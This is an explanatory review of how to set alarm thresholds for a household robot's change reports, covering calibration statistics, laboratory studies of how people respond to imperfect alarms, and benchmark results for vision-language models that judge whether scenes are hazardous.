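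The worst misses in Sandireddy's tests scored 0.00 because the detector had found nothing in the image, and no useful threshold can recover these. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar problem in earlier work on railway signals, where the method enlarges detected boxes to cover the whole signal. Enlarging can't help if there is no box, so two of three detectors could not meet the target. A robotics team must therefore keep a staged towel in its calibration set even if the detector never finds it, and give it the lowest possible score. If the team drops such cases, its 1% limit will apply only to hazards that the detector can find.

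Filtering out small objects has a similar effect. Sandireddy tried ignoring detections that covered less than 0.1% of the image, on the theory that they are often noise. At the 1% target, this raised the false-alarm rate from 9.2% to 19.1% for one detector and from 6.9% to 21.9% for the other. Some images contained only a tiny fire or a thin plume of smoke, so the threshold had to fall almost to zero to include them.

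### When the recordings no longer match the home

Conformal prediction depends on new hazards resembling the old ones, and a replay depends on later visits having similar noise. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) calibrates an alarm on normal runs of a two-armed robot. It warns that its guarantee does not strictly hold in real use, where conditions such as the environment, the operator's behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift can change.

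Correlated frames can make a calibration set look much larger than it is, since 300 frames of one towel still show only one hazard. If a team stages 30 hazards in each of ten kitchens, and hazards in the same kitchen tend to be missed together, it may have little more than ten independent observations. The lowest limit that ten observations can support is 1/11, or about 9%. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by using only one vehicle path from each driving scene. FOCUS reduces the weight of repeated views from the same direction, so that 100 frames count as much as 10 independent ones.

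In a new home, the detector may fail even if the threshold is still suitable. Xu and Sankar chose their threshold using data from four road junctions and tested it at a fifth, repeating this for each of the five. The system detected 86% of hidden vehicles with 97 false alarms per hour, almost the same as before. But when they also trained the sound classifier without data from the test junction, detection fell to 76% and false alarms rose to 282 per hour. At one junction it detected only one of six vehicles. A household robot can recalibrate on unchanged scenes on its first day in a home, but that won't help if the detector doesn't recognise the objects there.

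New lighting mainly affects calibrations based on unchanged scenes. FOCUS corrects for a change in exposure by subtracting the typical shift across the objects in a frame. Without this correction, its F1 in the small warehouse fell by 0.46 for either replaced or removed objects, depending on the revisit, and by 0.39 for the other. Because the same correction applies to the whole frame, it can't deal with a patch of sunlight on one worktop.

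Separate thresholds for daylight and lamplight would help, but a 1% limit on misses would then need at least 99 hazards for each threshold. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026), which tests AI on a safety check in surgical videos, sets separate limits for hospital groups only where it has at least 60 relevant examples.

Hazards unlike those in the calibration set are the most serious problem, because a detector can miss many of them and still meet its target on average. With Sandireddy's 5% target, the detectors missed more than 8% of the images that showed only smoke, which is often the first sign of a fire. They met the overall target because they found nearly all the images with both fire and smoke. A robot that found every knife could likewise meet its target while missing most of the flat towels.

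Feldman and colleagues tested the effect of leaving one type of failure out of the calibration data. They calibrated a drone's warning system to miss at most 5% of collisions, using 25 collisions from flights that all started in one half of a room. The miss rate rose sharply as more of the test flights started in the other half, near different obstacles. When a quarter of the calibration flights started in that other half, the miss rate stayed close to 5%. A calibration set therefore needs some examples of every important kind of hazard, even if the proportions are wrong. If one hazard in ten is of a new kind that the detector always misses, and it misses 5% of the rest, the overall miss rate is 14.5%.

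Improving the robot can also make its calibration out of date. When Feldman and colleagues made the drone avoid the states their system had flagged as unsafe, its crash rate fell from 52% to 32% of flights, and the remaining crashes clustered at the corners of obstacles. If engineers teach a robot to keep towels off the hob, its remaining hazards will be of other kinds, and the old calibration set will provide little information about them.

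### When to recalibrate and what to log

A team should recalibrate after any update to the detector, since the same score can mean something different afterwards, and also when the robot moves to a new home, gets a new camera or starts a new kind of task. Between these events, the robot can film an unchanged room twice, by different routes and under different lighting, and count the entries in the change report. If the count repeatedly exceeds the budget, the team should review the threshold.

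Missed hazards need a separate check. Feldman and colleagues suggest comparing each new case with the calibration set and watching for a run of unusual ones. A simple version is to stage 20 new hazards every few months. If the true miss rate is still 1%, the chance of two or more misses is less than 2%, so two misses are good evidence that something has changed.

The log should contain the score of every object, including those left off the report, because otherwise nobody can work out which objects would have been reported at a different threshold. It should also record the detector version, the threshold, the lighting, the camera path, the places the robot did not see again, and the checker's verdict on each entry.

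Those verdicts alone are not enough to set a new threshold. Checkers judge only what is on the report, so every hazard they confirm has a score at or above the current threshold. A team that recalibrated on these hazards alone could never lower the threshold, and might raise it each time. The log must therefore also include hazards that people found for themselves, with the score the detector gave each hazard.

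Collecting enough hazards this way is slow. If one task in 50 leaves a hazard, 99 hazards take about 4,950 tasks, which is four and a half years for a robot that does three tasks a day. A fleet of 100 such robots would need about 17 days, but only if people noticed and reported every hazard. Staging hazards will be more reliable for most teams.

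## Laboratory experiments on people who receive imperfect alarms

Calibration can control how many false entries a checker receives, but not how the checker responds to them. Psychologists have studied such responses mostly with alarms. In a typical experiment, a student uses a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while a computer monitors a second display and sounds an alarm when it detects a fault. The experimenters program the computer to make errors and measure how the student's responses change.

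### Compliance and reliance

In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish two ways of depending on a warning system: compliance, the tendency to act when an alert appears, and reliance, the tendency not to act while there is no alert. A householder complies with a change report by going to the hob when the report lists the towel, and relies on it by staying out of the kitchen when the report lists nothing dangerous.

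Joachim Meyer's earlier work led researchers to expect that false alarms would damage only people's response to alarms, and misses only their response to silence. False alarms lower the share of alarms that are true, so a rational person would react to them by doubting the alarms. Misses make silence a less reliable sign that all is well, so the same person would react to them by watching the display even when it is quiet.

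### The cry-wolf effect and response matching

The cry-wolf effect occurs when people respond more slowly or less often to alarms after a run of false ones. The name comes from Breznitz, who in the 1980s studied how people react to the threat of an electric shock. In one version of his experiment, participants received three successive warnings before the shock and had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. Few others acted after the later warnings, which came closer to the shock.

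James Bliss and colleagues measured how often people respond to alarms when different shares of the alarms are true. Most participants responded at about the rate at which alarms were true, so if 75% were true, they responded to about 75%. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a dissertation that reviews this research, Schuler (2024) notes that just under 10% instead answered every alarm when 75% were true or ignored every alarm when only 25% were.

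Matching is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. A person who answers a random 25% of alarms misses 75% of the real emergencies. In setting A's kitchen report, where one entry in 29 is hazardous, a person who matched would act on 3% of entries and almost always leave the towel on the hob.

A checker can usually do better, because the entries on a change report look different from one another. Schuler describes four experiments in which Manzey and colleagues (2014) had people supervise a simulated chemical plant where between 10% and 90% of alarms were true. When few alarms were true, many participants who could not check them ignored a large share. Participants who could look up the plant's true state ignored far fewer, even when checking took more work. But they began to ignore alarms again when their other work became more demanding.

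A change report should therefore show before and after pictures beside each entry, so that the checker can judge the entry without walking to the kitchen. The pictures may help less if the checker is a remote operator supervising other robots at the same time.

### False alarms compared with misses

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested Meyer's distinction on 32 students. Each student tracked a target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key when its value left a safe range. Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which contained a fault. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that were right on 60% of trials. One caught all 40 faults but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without a fault. The other never sounded falsely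 but missed 32 of the 40 faults. The researchers told these two groups which kind of error to expect.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report a fault, all trials | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Time to report a fault after a true alarm | | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Ability to tell faults from normal readings (d′, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

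As expected, students whose alarm missed faults tracked the target less well than those with a perfect alarm, because they kept looking at the gauge, but they responded to the few alarms they heard as quickly as any other group. Students who received false alarms were slow to respond to true ones, and they also tracked the target less well than the perfect-alarm group during trials in which the alarm stayed silent.

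In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eye movements of people flying a simulated drone with a monitor that was 60% reliable. Frequent false alarms drew their eyes to the system gauges and away from their other tasks.

Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more harm than misses. But judging from their figures, the false-alarm group still reported 93% of the faults, against about 96% in the group whose alarm missed most of them. The groups differed more in speed and in needless reports. The false-alarm group reported a fault on about 30% of the trials that had none, compared with 18% in the other group. A three-second delay in responding to a robot's report of a towel on a cold hob would not matter much.

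The groups also heard different numbers of alarms, 72 and 8, and Dixon and colleagues suggest that the interruptions themselves may have disrupted the tracking. A change report arrives once, so it would avoid that part of the harm.

Misses, however, would be much worse in a kitchen than in this experiment. The students caught 95% of the faults that their alarm missed, because the gauge was on the same screen and they knew the alarm was unreliable. A householder who has gone to bed can't see the hob. Householders would also have little chance to learn that the report misses hazards. If one task in 50 leaves a hazard and the report omits 30% of hazards, a miss happens about once in 167 tasks, or once in eight weeks at three tasks a day. Most of those misses may cause no harm that anyone notices.

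People react strongly to misses when they find out about them. In an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010), which Schuler summarises, blind compliance (acting on an alarm without checking it) fell by about a quarter when the share of true alarms fell from 90% to 70%. Blind reliance (trusting silence without checking) fell by as much when the share of silences that were correct fell only from 98% to 93%.

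Schuler's own meta-analysis of 22 studies did not clearly confirm this difference. Blind compliance rose about seven points for each ten-point rise in the share of true alarms, and blind reliance rose about nine points for each ten-point rise in the share of safe silences. The gap between these two increases could easily be due to chance.

In the meta-analysis, people checked more alarms as the alarms became less accurate. When fewer than about 70% of alarms were true, they checked more often than they complied blindly. Precision is 34% at setting A and 54% at setting B, so this evidence suggests that checkers would verify entries more often than accept them unchecked at either setting. However, the estimate of how often people check comes from only three studies.

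### The 70% reliability figure

People are usually said to do better without an aid if its reliability is below about 70%. This figure comes from a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon, who collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies in which people did the same task with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each comparison +1 if the aid helped significantly, −1 if it hurt significantly and 0 otherwise, with a few scores of ±2 where a study had tested several levels of reliability. A straight line fitted to the scores against reliability crossed zero at 70% (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%).

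The US Federal Aviation Administration had reason to check this figure, because it was deciding whether to show controllers more warnings from a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft. For Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, the scoring was a weakness, since a small effect counts as significant in a large study and a large effect may not in a small one. They used effect sizes instead, dividing the difference between the two conditions by the standard deviation. After dropping studies without a proper unaided comparison and adding three others, they had 34 comparisons from 12 studies and fitted the line

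effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

This crosses zero at 65%, close to the earlier figure, but the confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and without those two there would be no crossover. Both came from the same research group and used similar simulated flying tasks.

In both of those studies, people also had other work to do. In the 19 comparisons where the aided task was the only task, average performance was always better with the aid, although not always significantly. One of these aids, for a visual search, was useful even though only 23% of its alerts were true, a lower precision than that of setting A. A checker who sits down to read a change report is closer to these single-task participants than to the ones flying drones. This is the best laboratory evidence that people can benefit from a report in which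 most entries are false.

The 70% figure is also unusable as a target for change reports because Wickens and Dixon define reliability as the share of all cases that the aid gets right, including those where it correctly stays silent. By that measure, both kitchen settings and even an empty report pass easily. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with the aircraft conflict program, which passed if they counted every pair of aircraft that it correctly ignored and failed if they counted none. They also looked for a crossover in the share of alerts that are true, which would suit a change report better, but found no reliable relationship between that share and performance.

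### The same detector with fewer threats

Schuler ran a further experiment that separates the quality of a detector from the rarity of what it detects. 125 students acted as drone operators for 100 trials of ten seconds each. They tracked a target with a joystick while an automated aid announced whether any of four camera images showed a person. They could accept or reject the announcement, or switch screens to look for themselves.

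In all five groups, the aid caught 80% of threats and raised a false alarm on 40% of trials without a threat. The groups differed only in how often threats occurred, from 10% to 50% of trials, so the share of alarms that were true ranged from 18% to 67%. The table shows how students responded to alarms in the first and last 25 trials.

| True alarms | Ignored unchecked, first quarter | Ignored unchecked, last quarter | Checked, last quarter | Accepted unchecked, last quarter |
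|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 8% | 36% | 59% | 6% |
| 33% | 5% | 28% | 54% | 18% |
| 46% | 0% | 5% | 65% | 29% |
| 57% | 5% | 7% | 40% | 53% |
| 67% | 2% | 2% | 44% | 54% |

In the group with the fewest threats, the share of alarms that participants ignored without checking rose from 8% to 36% in less than half an hour, although their detector was no worse than the other groups'. People could come to ignore a household robot's alarms in the same way if the robot seldom leaves hazards. In the two groups with the fewest true alarms, participants were still ignoring more alarms as the session ended, so a short session may understate how many alarms people would ignore after months.

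Individual students differed widely from these averages. In the last quarter, 10 of the 25 students in the group with the fewest threats checked at least 90% of alarms, while 6 ignored at least 90%. A manufacturer that designed for the average checking rate would misjudge most of these students.

This experiment also gives some support to Meyer's original idea. In the group where only 18% of alarms were true, 96% of silences meant there was no threat. While these students ignored more alarms over time, the share of silences they trusted without checking rose from 47% to 66%. Contrary to what Dixon and colleagues found, frequent false alarms did not stop them from relying on silence.

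The scoring made it sensible to ignore alarms. On each trial, a student could earn up to ten points for tracking and five for a correct decision about the threat, with no further penalty for missing a threat. Students scored 3.97 fewer tracking points on trials when they switched screens to check. Checking an alarm was therefore better than ignoring it only if the chance of a threat exceeded 3.97/5, or 79%, and no group's alarms were that accurate. In the three groups where fewer than half of the alarms were true, the best strategy was to ignore all of them, so students there checked more often than the points justified.

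In the kitchen, where a miss is as bad as 500 reviews, the corresponding figure is 0.2%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a householder will ignore a third of entries about possible fires. But householders probably also learn from experience how often a warning is worth their time. The students learned quickly because they saw after every trial whether they had been right, whereas a householder who skips an entry normally doesn't find out.

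### Rare targets in visual search

A checker who looks at every entry may still fail to recognise the one that matters. People who search pictures miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in pictures cluttered with overlapping objects, a simplified form of baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

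Part of the reason is that people who seldom find anything give up on each picture sooner. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that these people also become less willing to call a doubtful object a target, which in signal detection theory is a stricter threshold. The person checking a robot's list therefore applies a second threshold after the robot's. A designer who lowers the robot's threshold to catch more hazards makes hazardous entries a smaller share of the list, which may cause the checker to raise theirs.

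If one task in 50 leaves a hazard, the checker sees one hazardous entry in 1,450 with setting A and about one in 930 with setting B. Both rates are far below 1%, so the stricter setting would hardly make hazards more familiar to the checker. Removing trivial entries could help more, because a report with three entries per task that still included every hazard would have one hazardous entry in 150.

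Some misses in these experiments may be slips that someone reading a list could correct. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer and found that they then missed few rare targets. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people still missed many when the task used more realistic baggage images. Someone checking a robot's change report can scroll back to an item they passed, but this only helps if they realise they made a mistake.

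Wolfe and colleagues had some success with short bursts of practice in which targets were common and people received feedback. Airport scanners use a related method, inserting images of fake weapons among the real bags. A company with professional checkers could do the same with staged hazards. If 2 reports in 100 contain a real hazard, adding staged hazards to 8 of the other reports raises the share containing a hazard to 10%. Sending householders reports of fake fires would be a bad idea, because they would soon have good reason to distrust the reports.

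### Graded alarms and stated confidence

A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, shows how probable the danger is rather than just turning on or off. For example, it may use different colours for "possible" and "likely". Graded alarms suit change reports because the software already has a probability for each entry, but their measured benefits are uneven.

In a 1988 test that Schuler describes, Sorkin and colleagues compared a graded alarm with four levels to an ordinary alarm while people tracked a target. The graded alarm helped only when the tracking was difficult. The study had about 8,000 trials but only six students. Fletcher and colleagues (2017) tested a graded display in a simulated search for enemy submarines. The display changed where people looked and how readily they reported a target, but didn't make them better at telling targets from other objects.

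People also make poor use of an aid's confidence. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, the aid gave participants a yes-or-no judgement and an estimate of its certainty on every trial. The aid was quite accurate, with a d′ of 3, about the same as the unaided students in the gauge experiment. Yet participants gave it too little weight, and the combined performance of person and aid was close to that of the worst model the researchers used for comparison. Pairs of people worked together much more efficiently than a person and the aid did.

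Another approach is to tell people in advance how accurate the system is, though the choice of statistic seems to matter. In a simulated combat task by Wang and colleagues (2009), people relied on the aid more appropriately when they knew how likely its identifications were to be right. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told people what share of faults an aid caught and what share of normal cases it correctly passed, and performance did not improve. Similarly, people in the threshold-setting experiments by Botzer and colleagues did better when given the chance of a fault than when given the detector's hit and false-alarm rates.

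The wording can have a large effect on understanding. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) asked 48 doctors to work out how likely a patient with a positive test was to be ill. The doctors got 10% of the answers right when given percentages and 46% right when given counts of people, such as how many with the disease and how many without it test positive. A report could likewise begin "about 10 of these 29 entries are real changes". Better understanding does not guarantee better decisions, though. In Schuler's tests, stating the aid's accuracy only made people adapt slightly faster.

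Reporting an accurate average could even do harm, because a householder who reads that one entry in 1,450 is dangerous has a good reason to stop reading. Giving each entry its own probability avoids this, because it can direct attention to the towel without also directing it to the plates. Checkers who underuse these probabilities would still benefit if the software sorted the list by them.

### Robots and lists

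The drone experiments are the closest of these studies to a robot that reports what it has seen, but their participants sat at a screen with a simulated aircraft. Meng, Sandoval and colleagues (2026), in *From Companion to Guardian*, built a graded alarm into a real four-legged robot for older people who live alone. The robot looks for signs such as a sudden fall, lying down, closed eyes or a call of distress. If it finds one, it asks "Are you okay?" and waits up to 60 seconds for an answer before raising the alarm. A fall followed by closed eyes cuts the wait to 40 seconds, and a fall followed by prolonged lying cuts it to 20.

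The question gives the person a chance to cancel a false alarm before it reaches anyone else. But the robot can treat someone as a possible casualty after they have been lying down for five seconds, so a siren could wake a person who is napping. Meng and colleagues ran 105 automated trials and 25 physical ones, all acted out by one researcher, to confirm that the robot followed its rules. A longer trial in people's homes would be needed to learn how older people respond to repeated unnecessary questions.

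Alarm experiments usually give people one warning at a time, so they don't measure how much attention a hazardous entry loses when the list grows from 13 entries to 29. The choice between the kitchen settings depends on that figure. An experiment could measure it directly by giving two groups change reports with pictures, one group at each length, and recording how many people act on a single hazardous entry. If 95% act on it in the short list, about 30 people per group would usually be enough to detect a fall to 66.5%, the point at which people would no longer catch more hazards with the longer list. Detecting a fall to 85% would take about 140 per group.

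The hazard would have to come after many hazard-free reports, because people who have just seen one hazard will look for another. Each participant would provide only one useful observation, after perhaps several weeks of routine reports. That makes the experiment slow and expensive, but a company with a few hundred robots already in homes could run it as part of an ordinary trial, with harmless staged objects in households that had agreed to take part.

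## Tests of AI models that judge hazards

A person may read 1,450 entries in setting A's reports for each hazard. An AI model could read the reports first and pass on only the entries that matter. It won't get bored, but it can drop a hazardous entry or pass on too many harmless ones.

### How errors combine over two stages

An AI checker has its own recall, the share of hazardous entries it passes on, and its own false-positive rate, the share of harmless entries it passes on. If its errors are independent of the detector's, then

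final hazard recall = detector's hazard recall × checker's recall

final needless entries = needless entries on the report × checker's false-positive rate

Setting A always lists the towel, along with 28 needless entries. A checker with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30% would cut those 28 to about eight and keep the towel on the list in 90% of kitchens. With setting B, which lists the towel 70% of the time, the same checker would leave about four needless entries but keep the towel on the list in only 63% of kitchens. A checker cannot restore a hazard that the detector left out, so adding a checker is a reason to lower the detector's threshold.

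Whether this is an improvement depends on how much a shorter list helps the reader notice hazards. Suppose they notice 95% of hazards on a short list and 85% on a list of 29. The AI checker keeps 90% of the hazards, so with it they find 90% × 95%, or 86%. That is about the same as without it, and they read 20 fewer entries. If they would have noticed 95% on either list, they miss nearly one more hazard in ten with the checker.

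The base-rate problem remains. With one hazard in 50 tasks, this checker would pass on about 480 harmless entries for each hazard. Its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.6% for one in ten of the entries it passes on to be a hazard.

A checker removes fewer false entries when it shares errors with the system it checks. Suppose a checker normally lets through 20% of false entries. It should leave about four of setting A's 19. But if evening light caused ten of the 19 and also misleads the checker every time, about 12 will remain.

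In this arrangement, misses shared by the detector and the checker lower recall less than independent misses do. If the checker missed only hazards that the detector had already left out, setting B's final recall would be 70% instead of 63%. Shared misses matter more when a team adds a second checker and lets an entry through if either one passes it. If two checkers each miss 10% of hazards, together they miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same hazards.

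### Emergencies and their look-alikes

In October 2023, firefighters in New York and Seoul responded to reports of fires that turned out to be high-definition videos of fireplaces. In *Better Safe Than Sorry?*, Choi, Lee and Song (2025) tested whether AI models make similar mistakes. They generated 100 pairs of images, each with an emergency and a safe scene that looks like it, such as a person who needs resuscitation and a class practising on a mannequin. They revised each image until all three people checking it agreed. In the resulting test, VERI, models judge whether each scene is dangerous or safe.

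All 17 vision-language models in the study recognised at least 70% of the emergencies, but called 31% to 96% of the safe images dangerous. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Released | Emergencies recognised | Safe images called dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 2025 | 100% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 91% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 97% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 98% | 54% |
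| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 2025 | 90% | 48% |
| InternVL3 8B | 2025 | 80% | 31% |

The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall. The paper's text gives 38% to 42% for the three commercial models (Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o), which doesn't match its own table.

These rates would overestimate false alarms in an ordinary kitchen, because the safe images were deliberately hard to judge. Ordinary sights, such as a plate in a cupboard, rarely look dangerous. Suppose that three of the 28 needless entries do look dangerous, for example because steam over a pan resembles smoke. If a checker lets through 54% of those and 2% of the rest, about two needless entries will remain.

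The models also raised false alarms on real photographs, so generated images were not the only cause. Across 25 pairs of real photographs, GPT-4o recognised 23 of the emergencies and called 11 of the safe scenes dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4 recognised all 25 emergencies but called 19 of the safe scenes dangerous.

In 88% to 98% of their errors, the models identified the objects correctly but misjudged the danger, so better cameras would not help. One model warned that a child's shirt could be a choking hazard.

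All 17 models wrongly classified seven safe images as hazardous. These included a storm on a drive-in cinema screen and ketchup that looked like blood. If the models' errors had been independent, the expected number would have been about 0.01. A manufacturer that issued a warning only when several of these models agreed would therefore remove fewer false alarms than the product of their false-alarm rates predicts.

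Choi and colleagues also told four models to answer "dangerous" only if there was a clear and immediate risk that required action. Precision rose and recall fell, much as they would with a stricter threshold.

The models' probabilities were less reliable than their answers. Qwen2.5-VL 72B's answers were clearly better than guessing, but its probabilities separated emergencies from safe scenes no better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.50. InternVL3 8B's probabilities did better, at about 0.72. A team that wants to sort a change report by an AI checker's probabilities should test them separately from the checker's answers.

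### Unusual scenes and dangerous ones

A change report consists largely of things that are no longer where they were, so a checker that treats anything out of place as dangerous will forward too many of them. *Hazard or Anomaly?* (Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this confusion. It defines a scene as hazardous if normal interaction with something in it could cause immediate harm, and as anomalous if something in it clearly violates expectations for that place. Of the 610 generated images in the test, 173 are both hazardous and anomalous, 111 are only hazardous, 113 are only anomalous and 213 are neither.

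The researchers conclude that models often mistake the unusual for the dangerous. Their main table doesn't show how often, because it combines false alarms on odd but harmless scenes with those on ordinary scenes. Even the best combination of model and prompt, Gemini 3 Flash (2025) with worked examples, got 23% of the hazard and anomaly labels wrong.

The wording of the prompt had a large effect on how well GPT-4.1 (2025) recognised hazards, as the table shows for three prompts. The false-positive rates follow from the precision and recall, because the researchers used equal numbers of images from each class.

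| Prompt | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Needless entries left out of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step: look for hazards, then anomalies, then decide | 0.71 | 0.97 | 40% | 11 |
| Few-shot: one worked example from each class | 0.80 | 0.90 | 23% | 6 |
| Instructions only | 0.69 | 0.95 | 43% | 12 |

The few-shot prompt produced fewer false alarms than the step-by-step prompt, but it also had lower recall. If the evidence follows bell curves of equal width, the two results lie on almost the same ROC curve, so the examples mainly raised the model's threshold for reporting a hazard. The instructions-only prompt had slightly more false alarms and slightly lower recall than the step-by-step prompt.

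A prompt therefore acts as a threshold, and a team can choose it by the same rule for weighing misses against reviews. If every kitchen has a hazard, the few-shot prompt saves about five reviews per report but loses 7% of hazards, so it is better only if a miss is less than about 70 times as bad as a review. If one kitchen in 50 has a hazard, that limit rises to about 3,500 times.

The best prompt for one set of images may do poorly on another. Few-shot prompts were generally the best for hazards on the researchers' own images but did badly on VERI. On VERI, the instructions-only prompt was significantly more accurate than the original VERI question. Allowing a separate answer for anomalies may have helped, but the cause is uncertain because the new prompt also added definitions and told the model that it was helping first responders.

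The labels have limits too. A few non-experts assigned them, and the team, like PhysioNet's organisers, left out disputed cases.

### Objects that often appear together in accidents

An AI model may report a fire hazard when a picture shows a towel and a hob, even if the towel is on its rail. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) studies a similar error on building sites, where an excavator can strike anyone who stands too close. Zhou edited photographs to make 355 pairs, each showing the same worker in the same scene, once near the excavator and once well away from it.

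The workers' distance made little difference to the models' answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) answered "hazard" for 85% of the near scenes, 74% of the far ones, and 66% of the quarter of far scenes with the most distant workers. InternVL3.5-8B (2025) answered "hazard" for every image.

When Zhou removed the worker from the scene, Qwen's rate fell to 11%. Adding a distant worker to that scene raised Qwen's hazard score 2.4 times as much as then moving the worker into the danger zone did. Qwen's answer depended mainly on whether a worker and an excavator were both present.

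However, Qwen's internal activations did contain information about where the worker was. A simple classifier trained on them distinguished near scenes from far ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.82, compared with 0.68 for the model's own answers. Using this classifier to correct the answers raised the share of far scenes that Qwen cleared from 36% to 58% at the same recall, a larger improvement than changing the threshold could achieve.

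The correction is not ready for real sites. In 140 unedited photographs, Qwen flagged 65 of the 70 violations but also 62 of the 70 compliant scenes. The classifier performed close to chance on these photographs, which had several workers and varied camera angles.

A household robot has an advantage here because its map already contains the distance between the towel and the hob. The software could give the checker that distance in words or apply a fixed rule, such as "cloth within 20 centimetres of a burner". A fixed rule is easier to test than a model's judgement, but it covers only the hazards that somebody thought to write down.

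### Warnings while the robot is working

*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can warn of an accident before it happens. It contains 438 videos of household robots doing something dangerous, some from a simulator and others from a video generator. For each video, annotators marked when the action began to head towards danger, when harm became hard to avoid and when the accident occurred.

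A warning scores 100 if it comes after the action turns dangerous and at least 0.2 seconds before harm becomes hard to avoid. The published results imply that later warnings score 50 or 25 if they still come before the accident. Warnings that come too early or after the accident score zero, as do missing warnings.

| Model | Flagged at any time | Too early | Full marks | After the accident or never | Score |
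|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B (2025) | 97% | 54% | 22% | 9% | 28.4 |
| HD-Guard (2026) | 87% | 25% | 15% | 32% | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.1 (2025) | 75% | 38% | 14% | 29% | 21.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 94% | 67% | 15% | 10% | 18.4 |

Claude Opus 4.1 flagged many more of the dangerous videos than GPT-5.1 but had a lower score, because it warned too early in two-thirds of them. An early warning could make a moving robot stop needlessly. Timing matters less for a change report, so the column for videos flagged at any time is more relevant.

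That column can't show whether a model is a good checker, though, because every video contains a hazard, which leaves no safe scenes for measuring false alarms. Early warnings are only a rough substitute for false alarms, partly because the annotators' first estimates of when the danger began differed by 1.1 seconds on average.

HD-Guard, the researchers' own system, combines a fast model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, with a slower one, Qwen3-VL-30B. The fast model labels each frame green, yellow or red. Red triggers an alarm at once, green triggers no action, and yellow sends a few recent frames to the slower model for a decision. HD-Guard scored 24.9, compared with about 18 for the fast model alone, and added almost no delay. But it never warned in 13% of the videos, and in another 19% it warned only after the accident.

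The same design could work for change reports. Entries that are plainly dangerous would go straight to the person, plainly harmless ones would stay off the list, and a stronger model would judge the rest. The recall would be

share of hazards marked red + share marked yellow × recall of the stronger model

Suppose the first model marks 40% of hazards red, 50% yellow and 10% green, and the stronger model recognises 90% of the hazards sent to it. Sending only the yellow entries to the stronger model gives a final recall of 40% + 45%, or 85%. Sending the red entries as well would reduce it to 81%. In either case, the hazards marked green are missed. A video monitor may catch such a hazard in a later frame, but in a change report the first model usually checks each change only once, so the threshold for marking a change green should be very strict.

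### Reading a list instead of a picture

Some models make the opposite error and miss hazards. In *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 1,207 generated images of laboratories, 37% of which contained a hazard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) recognised only 47% of the hazardous scenes, with a precision of 94%. These figures imply that it flagged about 2% of the safe scenes.

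This checker is much stricter than Claude Sonnet 4 was on VERI, but the model is not the only difference between the two tests. The laboratory prompt told models to judge only what was directly visible, and a scene counted as hazardous only if something had already gone wrong, such as a spill. A bottle of flammable liquid in its proper place counted as safe. The contrast suggests that AI checkers do not always err on the side of caution.

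The models did much better with a written list of the objects, their condition and how they were related than with an image. F1 rose from 0.62 with images to 0.94 with lists for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 0.86 to 0.96 for Gemini 3 Pro (2025). However, Chakraborty and colleagues had generated the images from these lists, so the lists contained the important facts without errors. When the models first had to write their own lists from the images, Claude's F1 reached only 0.70 and Gemini's did not improve.

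A change report is a written list, so an AI checker may judge it better than it judges video if the entries are accurate and contain the right details. The entry "towel now on the hob, touching the front burner" describes the danger, which "towel moved" leaves out. General descriptions may not be enough. When Indukuri and colleagues replaced their images with neutral paragraphs, GPT-4.1's recall with few-shot prompts fell from 0.90 to 0.82, with no gain in precision.

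An older study tested something closer to a checker reading a household report. In *Don't forget to put the milk back!*, Mullen, Goyal and colleagues (2024) placed up to five hazards in each of 1,000 simulated home scenes. They gave GPT-4 (2023) a list of where objects were, such as medication on the living-room floor. When the prompt asked it to label every line with a category such as "normal" or "unsafe for children", GPT-4 found 94% to 96% of the hazards. Without these categories, it found at most 39%.

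A team should therefore ask its checker for a verdict on every entry, not just whether the list contains anything dangerous. Separate verdicts also make it easier to find out later why the person was not told about a hazard.

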